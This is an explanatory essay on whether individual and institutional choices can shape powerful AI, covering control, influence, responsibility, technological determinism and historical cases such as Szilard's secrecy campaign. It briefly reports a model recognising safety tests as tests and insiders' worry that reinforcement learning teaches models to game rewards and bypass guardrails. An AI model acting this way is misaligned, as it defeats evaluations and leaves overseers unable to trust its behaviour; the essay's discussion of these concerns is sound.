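# Can individual and institutional choices shape the outcome of powerful AI when nobody controls it?

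## What does it mean to shape an outcome that nobody controls?

In the second half of 2026, staff and leaders of the companies building the most capable AI systems said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and that no company could slow the whole field alone, but they kept building it.

Leaders of AI companies have called for slowing or limiting AI development while continuing to pursue more capable models. In July, more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote "We must slow the pace" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). By late November, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice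 as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked for limits on future systems in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

"No company can slow AI alone" is ambiguous, because a company can slow its own work but can't make its rivals slow down too. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. But the outcome people worry about depends on all the companies. The question is therefore what a person or institution can achieve with only partial control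 over the outcome, and what they are then responsible for.

### Control, influence and difference made

People control an outcome when it happens if, and only if, they decide that it should. By that standard, Anthropic's leaders control when they start training a model, barring accidents, but not when anyone first trains a model that powerful. Control is always over a particular outcome, and people who control a small, immediate one often don't control the distant one they care about.

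AI companies also use "control" more narrowly, to mean keeping a running system within limits that people set. Altman and Brockman used it this way when they warned that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", a line that The Business Times quoted in *‘Beyond our control’*. Control over the outcome of AI is the broader ability of a person or group to determine how things turn out overall.

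Influence is weaker than control and much more common. A person influences an outcome by changing its probability, timing or form without being able to guarantee it. A safeguard that blocks most requests for help with a cyberattack makes an attack less likely. Anthropic's delay changes the timing if nobody else fills the gap. OpenAI changed the form of an outcome when it limited the release of its model GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

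The difference a choice makes is the gap between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody observes the world without it, so people can argue about the difference for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents Anthropic's founding idea as a claim about this difference. The idea was that by building carefully and setting an example, the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), induces others to race as well. Both could be right, because Anthropic could spread safer practices and also make everybody hurry more. Its overall effect is the sum of the two, which is very hard to work out.

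An invented example shows how much can hang on influence without control. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people is 10%, and that one decision lowers it to 9.9%. Whoever takes the decision controls nothing, since the catastrophe remains almost as likely as before. But the expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the number who would die, falls from 800 million to 792 million:

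(0.100 − 0.099) × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

The decision prevents 8 million deaths in expectation. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and a catastrophe kills everyone in 100 of them without the decision and in 99 with it. Suppose also that the decision never causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Then everyone survives regardless in 900 futures, everyone dies regardless in 99, and the decision saves everyone in one. The 8 million is an average across all 1,000 futures, and is not the number saved in any of them. The person who made the decision will almost certainly not have changed the outcome, and will probably never know whether they did.

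The numbers are also somewhat suspect. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point, and a tenth of a point is a lot to claim for one decision, because a hundred such reductions would eliminate a 10% risk. A decision that cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would still prevent 80 deaths in expectation. But at that scale, an engineer may not know whether she is lowering or raising the risk, since a cautious step can lead a rival to hurry. Likewise, a careless decision that raises the risk from 10% to 10.1% causes 8 million deaths in expectation, even though the person who makes it doesn't control the outcome either.

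### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has at least as many uses as "control", and a second invented case helps to distinguish them. A company asks an engineer to approve the release of a new model. The test results look good, but the testers suspect that the model recognised many of the tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour weaker evidence than it seems. She approves the release. Three months later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

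Researchers have had a similar reservation about a real model. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice non-profit, researchers who tested Astra found that it identified tests as tests about half the time. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

The engineer is causally responsible for the attack if her approval contributed to it. This is a factual claim that doesn't imply she deserves blame; the firm that supplied the electricity contributed too. Blameworthiness means deserving blame for a past act or its result. Whether the engineer is blameworthy depends on what she knew, what she should have checked and how hard her managers pushed her.

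Answerability requires less. She is answerable if others can fairly ask her to account for the approval, whether or not she deserves blame for it. The hospital's patients may ask why she signed, and she may have an excellent reply, but she cannot reasonably tell them that the matter has nothing to do with her.

Causation, blame and answerability all concern what she has already done, while forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to something from now on. Before she signs, she may have a duty to find out how much the reservation matters. After the attack, she may have a duty to help close the gap and warn other hospitals.

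A person can be responsible in one of these senses and not in the others. If the engineer had ignored the reservation out of laziness and no criminal had ever misused the model, she would deserve blame for her approval without having caused any harm. If the criminals had fooled every reasonable safeguard, she might have helped cause the attack without deserving blame. A colleague who joins the company a week later and takes over monitoring the model did not cause the attack and is not to blame for it, but he now has a duty to prevent the next one. People who say that nobody is responsible for how AI turns out usually mean that nobody is to blame. Even if they are right, the colleague still has that duty.

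### Four claims that people run together

People arguing about AI easily shift between four different claims: that nobody can control the outcome, that nobody can influence it, that nobody is responsible for it, and that people should act as if they have a choice. The first two describe what people are able to do, the third is a moral judgement, and the fourth is advice.

People can influence an outcome they don't control. A decision that lowers a risk from 10% to 9.9% does this, and so does medical treatment, which changes the odds of recovery even though no doctor can guarantee it. Amodei relies on this distinction in his November essay. He grants that nobody can bring the risks of AI to zero, but he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz partly agrees, since he thinks careless builders can certainly make the risks much worse.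 But he doubts that careful work and a moderate amount of caution can make them small enough, and he thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. They disagree about how much influence builders have, which logic alone cannot settle.

A lack of control also does not imply that nobody is responsible. That would follow only if people were responsible solely for what they can guarantee, which would excuse almost everyone from almost everything. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is responsible for doing so, even though he does not control whether a car is coming. A lifeguard cannot guarantee that nobody drowns, but she has a duty to watch the water, and parents can fairly ask whether she did. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deserve blame for a result decided by luck, in addition to blame for the act. But the engineer is answerable for her signature whichever side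 wins, because she could choose whether to sign.

Having no influence over the course of AI would be far more serious than having no control over it. Nobody can have a duty to prevent what no action could prevent, so if that course were fixed, nobody would have forward-looking responsibility for it.

The advice to act as if one has a choice needs its own defence. An engineer who can refuse to sign has a choice, so the words "as if" add nothing for her. They matter to someone who cannot tell whether their choice will have any effect. The advice may be good for that person, but following it is no evidence that the choice has an effect, and does not give it one.

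### Who decides what

People make these choices at several levels. An engineer decides how to build or test one component, and whether to put her name to it. A team sets methods and standards for its part of the work. Members of a profession sustain norms, the written or unwritten standards of conduct they expect of one another, though no office issues decisions for the profession. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was hoping for something like a norm when he wrote in September that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace, as The Straits Times reported. A company decides what to train and whether to release it. A state decides what companies must do, must disclose or must not do.

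The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. California's legislators needed a measurable threshold, so they used computing power. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including those used for later modifications, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take about three years to do that many. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, because engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of it.

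Training a frontier model takes several stages, which often overlap and are sometimes carried out by different developers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review. Developers and data workers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet and clean them. Teams write filters to remove duplicates and harmful material. A team may therefore decide whether to remove texts that contain dangerous knowledge long before any executive has a model to review.

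Pretraining comes next. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This takes so much computing power that the company's leaders decide when it starts. States can also influence pretraining by restricting access to the chips it requires.

Engineers next shape how the model behaves. They fine-tune it on human-labelled examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for passing tests. Whoever writes the tests may have more influence than their rank suggests. Daily Sabah, in *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, reported insiders' worry that reinforcement learning can teach advanced systems to game the rewards and bypass their guardrails.

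The company then tests the model and decides who may use it. Its own staff usually get access first, and they can use the model for research, including research on its successor, so allowing internal use is itself a serious decision. Amodei's November proposals would require risk assessments at the start of training, at the start of internal use and before general release, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Executives decide on general release and choose the safeguards for it, and monitoring continues afterwards.

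Executives have much control over these steps, and outsiders have few ways to check them. As 80,000 Hours points out, each company sets its own safety lines, grades its own models and can change the lines whenever it likes. The same goes for pauses. The sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches observed in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for the run to begin. According to Daily Sabah, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing that autumn over whether to release new models or even to go on training them, though the decision was not theirs to make.

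California has mostly required AI developers to disclose information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks, creates a way to report critical incidents, and extends whistleblower protections. California Assembly analysts called this approach very light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. His veto was one official's decision, and it changed what every developer in the state had to do.

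Choices at one level change what is possible at another. Whistleblower protection makes it less risky for an engineer to speak up. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work over a few months and was moving more than a hundred others, which changes what its teams can do. Individuals can also influence companies. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, though he is not a neutral source. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, but he worries that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

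## Is the course of AI fixed whatever anyone decides?

These choices would matter little if AI were bound to develop in much the same way whatever people chose. Technological determinism is a family of views which hold that technology shapes society and develops along a path that human decisions barely alter. Scholars mostly use the term to criticise one another, and few people call themselves determinists. But the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that these views include serious claims about history, and he proposed a mechanism that would make some of those claims true.

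The definition combines two claims, one about where technology comes from and one about what it does to people, and someone can accept either without the other. A government might steer research closely and still be unable to stop the results from changing how its citizens live. Or nobody might steer invention, while each society takes up only the inventions that suit it. Both claims also come in degrees. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, from a weaker one, in which society also acts on technology but technical momentum counts for more. The meaning of both claims also depends on what people count as technology. If the word covers a machine and the firms, laws and habits around it, then "technology shapes society" means little, because most of society is already part of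 the technology.

### Inventions that arrive more than once

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that inventions follow from the state of the culture, so that once people have boats and steam engines, somebody will put an engine in a boat. If they were right, the loss of any one inventor would have made little difference, because someone else would usually have made the same invention soon after.

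The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He argued that several people usually make the same discovery independently, and that many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because rivals drop their work when somebody else publishes first. He still recognized genius in scientists like Lord Kelvin, who he said made alone a long series of discoveries that it took many other scientists to duplicate.

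Duplicates are weaker evidence of inevitability than they look, though. Derek de Solla Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, compared Merton's counts with pure chance. Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are within reach, and that researchers make 1,000 finds, each landing on one of the discoveries at random. The number of discoveries that exactly k researchers make is then about

1,000 × e^(−1) / k!

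which gives 184 discoveries made twice and 61 made three times. Merton had counted 179 and 51. The match proves little, since the total of 1,000 is arbitrary, but in the same imaginary world nobody makes 368 of the discoveries at all. Duplicates can be common while more than a third of what people could have found goes missing.

If each possible discovery were found five times on average instead of once, fewer than 1% would be missed. Frontier AI is probably closer to the five-find case, because several rich companies and many university groups pursue similar goals, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. But for the same reasons, their finds are far from random. Researchers who all follow one promising method will almost certainly find what it leads to, but may leave other methods unexplored for decades.

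The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that inventions have to come in a particular order. The steam mill had to follow the hand mill, and nuclear power had to wait for electricity. As evidence, he cited simultaneous discovery, the rarity of sudden leaps (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500) and how predictable technology had seemed in broad outline. He admitted that none of this was proof, since it is easy to look at what came second and conclude that it had to come second.

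His better argument is that inventors cannot get far ahead of what people know, and that they need industries that can make the parts. James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder, and Charles Babbage designed a calculating machine before anyone could build it properly. Many industries also have to change together, which takes capital that a society accumulates slowly.

AI fits this account well. A frontier model needs fast chips, data centres and a huge amount of digital text, so nobody could have trained one in 1967, however clever they were. Once companies had these, many people could see roughly what to try.

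Heilbroner's claim that inventions come in a fixed order applied only to societies that want to develop productive technology, and he distinguished between discovering a machine and putting it to use. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven device in the first century, but more than sixteen centuries passed before steam engines did much useful work. A fixed order of invention limits how early a technology can arrive, but it doesn't make its arrival inevitable.

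### How competition can fix a path

Dafoe's answer is competition, in a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies try out different tools and different ways of organising work and war around them. Societies that adopt the ones that bring a military or economic advantage win wars and grow richer, while those that don't lose territory, trade or independence, or copy the winners to avoid losing. After enough rounds, the technologies in use are mostly the ones that helped their users compete, whether or not anybody preferred that result. The theory doesn't require technology to have a will of its own. People make real choices at every step, but choices that put their makers at a serious disadvantage tend not to last.

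The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were describing this kind of pressure in their own work, where they could all dislike the pace of AI development and still keep it up.

Japan's rulers allowed very little foreign trade for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades, a new government had built railways and a modern army. China's Qing dynasty also faced foreign threats, and Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why it failed to modernise its state when Japan succeeded. They start by observing that states are not equally able to copy what works elsewhere. A determinist can cite both countries as evidence, since Japan adapted and grew powerful while China lost wars and territory. But China also shows that the penalty for failing to adapt can come slowly, since its very large state failed to adapt for decades and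 the country survived to modernise later.

Dafoe uses scale to reconcile determinists with the historians who find accident and choice wherever they look closely. Suppose that two countries start out equally rich, and that one of them adopts a technology that raises its growth from 1% to 3% a year. The ratio between their incomes is then

after 10 years: (1.03 / 1.01)^10 ≈ 1.2

after 100 years: (1.03 / 1.01)^100 ≈ 7.1

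After a decade, the country that refused is somewhat poorer, and its people may accept that in order to live as they like. After a century, its rival is seven times as rich and can probably impose terms on it. It can therefore be true both that the country was free to choose over the decade and that over the century it had to adapt or fall under another country's power.

How long a country or company can safely decline a technology depends mostly on the size of the advantage it gives. If a technology raised annual growth from 1% to 21%, an economy that adopted it would, in about eleven years, be seven times the size of one that started equal but did not adopt it. No large economy has grown that fast for long, but some people expect similar growth from AI that speeds up its own development. They should also expect that a country or company could safely decline such AI only for a short time.

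The mechanism requires rivals who are not restrained by a common authority or agreement, and the pressure is weaker when those rivals are distant or feeble. The technology must also give its adopters an advantage. One that quickly ruined its users would not spread this way, but one that benefited them for ten years and ruined them in the eleventh could spread very widely, because competition favors what has worked so far.

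### The bicycle and the direction of research

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, objected to the idea that there is one best design for competition to find. Their approach, the social construction of technology, traces how different groups argue over what a machine is for. A typical bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel and was fast, hard to mount and easy to fall off. Athletic young men liked it partly because it was dangerous, while many women and older men thought it unsafe. These groups disagreed about which problem a bicycle was supposed to solve, so no engineer could have settled by measurement which design was best.

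The air tyre had a similar history. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not consider vibration much of a problem, and some laughed at the tyre. When riders with air tyres began winning races, the same cyclists came to see the tyre as a way to go faster. By the end of the 1890s the argument was largely settled, and most people used "bicycle" to mean a low machine with two wheels of similar size and air tyres.

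A determinist can reply that the low bicycle was both safer and faster, and would have won in the end. That may be true, and races are a form of competition, but people had chosen to hold races and to judge bicycles by speed. The bicycle is also a fairly easy case for Pinch and Bijker, because a country that kept using high-wheeled bicycles would not have lost its independence. Dafoe allows for such cases by treating his mechanism as one instance of a wider process of selection, in which taste and politics can also decide which designs survive. The question for each technology is then how much of the selection is due to war and trade.

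Even strong pressure to develop a technology can leave its design open. Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying. Gilfillan thought such a cluster could not be an accident. He was probably right that somebody was going to fly, but there were evidently many ways to do it.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply a similar idea to research. A firm can develop machines that replace workers or machines that help workers do new things, and either may be profitable. They argue that the firm's choice depends on taxes, workers' bargaining power, public research funding and what powerful people regard as progress. American taxes, for instance, are higher on hiring a person than on buying software to do the same job, which gives inventors a reason to work on automation.

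Energy is their most encouraging example. Governments subsidised solar and wind power when both were expensive, companies learned to make the equipment more cheaply, and in many places renewables now undercut fossil fuels. Competition drove much of the later progress, but under conditions that governments had changed. This is hard to reconcile with strict determinism about the direction of technology, but it's compatible with Dafoe's mechanism, because the subsidised technology became one that buyers wanted anyway. A country that steered its industry towards a permanently worse technology would have to protect that industry from foreign rivals or persuade other countries to do the same.

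### What is fixed about AI

People who call AI inevitable often don't specify what they mean. They might mean only that someone will build very powerful AI, or also that it's already settled when it will be built, who will build it, what form it will take and what rules will govern it. There is a good case that someone will build it whatever anyone decides, and a partial case that its form is fixed. The case that the date, the builder and the rules are fixed is weak.

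Chips and methods for building AI already exist, many teams know how to use them, and the advantages to companies and armies look large. If much more powerful systems are possible and rivals remain free to compete, somebody will very probably build them. A physical limit could prevent this, though recent progress makes it harder to believe that one is close. An agreement could also prevent it if it bound every serious rival and let each check on the others, because holding back would then no longer put any of them at a disadvantage. It would have to last a long time, because people would still know how to build the systems.

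Even if inventions come in a fixed order, their dates are not fixed, and Heilbroner explicitly declined to offer a timetable. When powerful AI arrives depends on how much money investors put in, how many chips manufacturers can supply and what governments allow. A one-year delay could matter a great deal to people who needed the year to learn how to test a dangerous system, even if it would go unnoticed in a history of the century. A group of companies or a government can affect the timing much more reliably than a single company such as Anthropic, whose rivals may go ahead while it waits.

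Who builds powerful AI is open for a different reason. Competition favours organisations with money, chips and skilled staff, which narrows the field to a few companies and states, but Dafoe's mechanism doesn't determine which of them will lead. If a frontier developer closed tomorrow, a determinist could predict with some confidence that others would take over its customers and hire its engineers, but not which of them would end up in the lead. Which one leads matters to everyone else to the extent that the developers would build different things.

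The form AI takes includes what a system can do, which requests it refuses, how well people can inspect its workings and how closely they supervise it. Competition affects all of these. Companies would be unlikely to keep a safeguard that doubled the cost of running a model unless the law required it, but one that cost little, or that customers asked for, could spread without a law. Developers have many design options between these extremes, and some early designs may become too hard to reverse. Companies can also choose between replacing workers and assisting them, as Acemoglu and Johnson describe, since they can sell both kinds of product.

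Heilbroner thought computers would certainly give society "the technician and the bureaucrat", but he would not say whether they would bring the capitalist or the commissar. He had in mind the Soviet Union, which used much the same industrial machinery as the United States under a very different government. He did expect similar machines to produce similar kinds of work and management, and the same may be partly true of AI. Governments compete with one another too, and one that fears losing its AI companies may weaken its rules to keep them. But governments also set some of the terms on which companies compete. California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53, choosing between sets of rules for the same technology in the same state, and nobody could have predicted his choices from a theory of invention.

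### When people believe that AI is inevitable

People's belief that the course of AI is inevitable may itself affect that course. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks, will transform society. They distinguish people who think this is certain from people who think it is likely, and argue that certainty rests more on philosophical views about history than on technical knowledge. To be certain, someone has to be sure that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the patterns of the distant past will continue, and that progress will keep accelerating.

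Past forecasts give reason to be cautious both about extending a growth curve and about assuming it will flatten. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, fitted a flattening curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to stop at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional, but he had used the sort of curve that sceptics recommend.

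Fisher and Severini end by warning that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. Companies and governments that think AGI is certain to arrive each have a strong reason to get there first, and they then spend money and effort that bring it closer. The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made a related argument in 1993, when he listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces that would produce superhuman machines.

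This is plausible, but Fisher and Severini argue for it without measuring it. Companies that thought AGI impossible would still compete to sell tools for writing software, and nobody has worked out how much of today's spending depends on belief in AGI. The effect is also limited. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who think a sound bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. This can happen because a bank needs its customers' confidence to survive. Engineers' belief in a machine brings in money and talent, but it can't make an impossible machine work.

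Beliefs about AI may also be self-defeating. Jedlička complains that scenarios of gradual human decline leave out the people who would resist, and he expects some of the largest disruptions to come from society's reaction to the prospect of advanced AI. People who hear that AI will soon take their jobs may organise against it, and could slow it down. A forecast that AI is inevitable could therefore lead voters to slow its development, even if it also leads investors to speed it up.

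Governments also describe AI as inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites an earlier study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which found that policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that this reinforces itself, because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same fatalism in writing about AI risk by people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress and people concerned with present harms. They overstate the fatalism of some of these texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone, asks governments for an "off switch", which suggests it thinks AI can still be stopped.

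Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. If the public believes a technology is coming whatever anyone does, it has less to discuss, because the only decision left to voters is how to adjust.

### Prediction or excuse

Leaders of AI companies appear to gain from saying that AI is inevitable. Investors pay more for a share in a future they think is certain, and regulators may hesitate to obstruct it. The people who built AI also can't be blamed for it if nobody could have stopped it. So it is reasonable to suspect that talk of inevitability is a way of avoiding responsibility.

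*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to a "path to the Intelligence Age", and explains recent progress by saying that "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this makes a long series of bets by particular companies and investors look like a fact of nature. There is less evidence that Amodei presents AI's course as fixed. He comes closest to calling something inevitable in a passage mainly about democracy and the rule of law, which he thinks AI could help to spread, and even there he claims only "a statistical tendency".

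Barkett does not accuse either man of bad faith. Because two rivals with such different styles wrote similarly structured essays, he concludes that something about leading such a company encourages this kind of writing, though he allows that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. Two essays are a small sample, and he has no evidence about how readers interpreted them. Amodei's later writing fits the pattern less well. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace, which would make little sense if he thought nobody could influence it.

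The history of the prediction also counts against the simplest version of the suspicion. John McCarthy argued in 1961 that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems, I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1966, and Vinge announced a coming singularity in 1983. None of them was defending a frontier developer. People who already believed such predictions were also especially likely to found or join AI companies, so the belief may often have come before the financial interest. A prediction can be convenient for the person who makes it and still be sincere and correct. A doctor who predicts that influenza will spread this winter is not making excuses, and may be trying to get people vaccinated.

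According to Barkett, both essays suggest that the companies are indispensable to a good future. Someone who thinks AI will arrive regardless can consistently say this only if the way it arrives is still open. In that case, the companies can fairly be asked to account for their part in it. Their leaders also can't fairly take credit for the diseases that AI cures while treating the harm it does as inevitable.

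AI developers' forecasts also differ from the doctor's forecast of influenza because developers help cause what they predict, while she does not spread the disease. When the head of a frontier developer predicts that powerful AI will exist within a few years, he is partly forecasting what his rivals will do and partly announcing his own company's plans.

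## Have single people or small groups changed the course of a technology before?

If people can change when a technology arrives and what form it takes, some people in the past should have done so. The many apparent examples in biographies are a biased sample, because biographers choose their subjects partly for seeming to have had this influence. Two teams of economists used a less biased method, comparing what happened before and after important people died.

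### When national leaders die

A country's economy often changes course when its leader changes, but a failing economy can also force a leader out. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying only leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since such deaths rarely depend on the state of the economy. Among 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 deaths they could use. For each death, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

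Growth did not rise or fall on average, and there was no reason to expect it to, because some leaders are better than their successors and some are worse. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. Let θ be the extra annual growth, in percentage points, that comes from a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 points. If a leader's quality tells you nothing about the successor's, the variance of the changes should exceed its normal level by a factor of

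1 + 5θ² / 6²

where 5 is the number of years in each average. The measured factor was 1.31, which makes θ about 1.5. A country that grows 1.5 points faster for a decade ends up about 16% richer, which is a lot to attribute to one person. The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. If leaders had no effect, chance would produce changes at least this large about 6% of the time by one of the two tests and 2% by the other.

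The effect depended heavily on institutions. For 29 autocrats the factor was 1.62 and θ was about 2.1, while for 22 democratic leaders the factor was 1.00, the value expected by chance. The effect was clearest for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties and undetectable for the 15 whose regimes had parties, though these groups are small. In Mozambique, one of the more dramatic examples, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

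The test measures the difference between a leader and the next one. A prime minister might have a great deal of influence, but if her party replaced her with someone who had the same policies, growth would not change and the test would not detect her influence. The finding that it mattered less who was in charge in democracies could therefore mean that parliaments and courts restrained the leaders, or that parties picked similar successors.

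It is much harder to say which leaders mattered. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. Jones and Olken's figures suggest that noise is the reason. With annual noise of 6 points, the difference between two five-year averages has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, more than twice the effect of a fairly good leader. An effect that is detectable across 57 deaths is therefore very hard to detect from one. Historians who study a single decision have the same problem, and they usually lack figures that would reveal it.

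### When eminent scientists die

Economic growth is different from technology, and presidents have powers that scientists lack, but Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) applied a similar method to research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* Among 12,935 elite academic life scientists, about 5% of the profession, they identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to find the small fields in which each of these scientists had worked, and compared those fields with similar ones whose star scientists were still alive.

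After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field. The working paper by Azoulay and colleagues found that scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more on average. Many of them came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the field, not because the star controlled grants or journals. But fewer of them entered after the death when the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

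A single eminent scientist can therefore affect which ideas a field pursues, sometimes by discouraging the alternatives. This does not mean the field needed the star, since other people soon entered it and some of their work was very influential. The star affects the direction of research more than whether it happens at all. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently, such as particle physics, where a few enormous teams do most of the work. Frontier AI, with its huge and expensive projects, probably resembles particle physics more than a small corner of biology.

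### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, tried to influence the development of nuclear weapons by keeping research out of print. In 1933 he began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons, which hit other nuclei. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The leading British physicists thought the idea was unworkable and suspected that he wanted money.

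In early 1939 Szilard learned that scientists had split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released enough neutrons, a bomb might be possible. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next. Only two groups were then doing the crucial experiment, one at Columbia University with Szilard and Enrico Fermi, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

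Fermi's first answer to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!", but he agreed to follow the majority. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Joliot-Curie refused in April. He believed in open science, he needed to publish first to get money for work on nuclear power, and he doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. A news agency had also wrongly reported that Americans had already published the key result. Szilard had weakened his own case by promising in his first letter to send a telegram if the Americans agreed on anything. When none came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea.

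The French published their estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission on 22 April, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. If Joliot-Curie had agreed not to publish, those warnings would probably have come later, but perhaps only by months. Fission was already public, two of its discoverers worked in Berlin, and German physicists could have done the experiment themselves.

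According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, self-censorship largely collapsed at this point but revived in 1940. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later called plutonium, suitable for bombs. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good material for slowing them down in a reactor. He thought it absurd to keep this secret, but did so after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors, without government involvement, to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them.

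German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it, and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the best evidence that Szilard's campaign made a large difference, but it is shaky. Some historians think German officials rejected carbon mainly because it was expensive to purify. The German project also had far fewer resources than the American one. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

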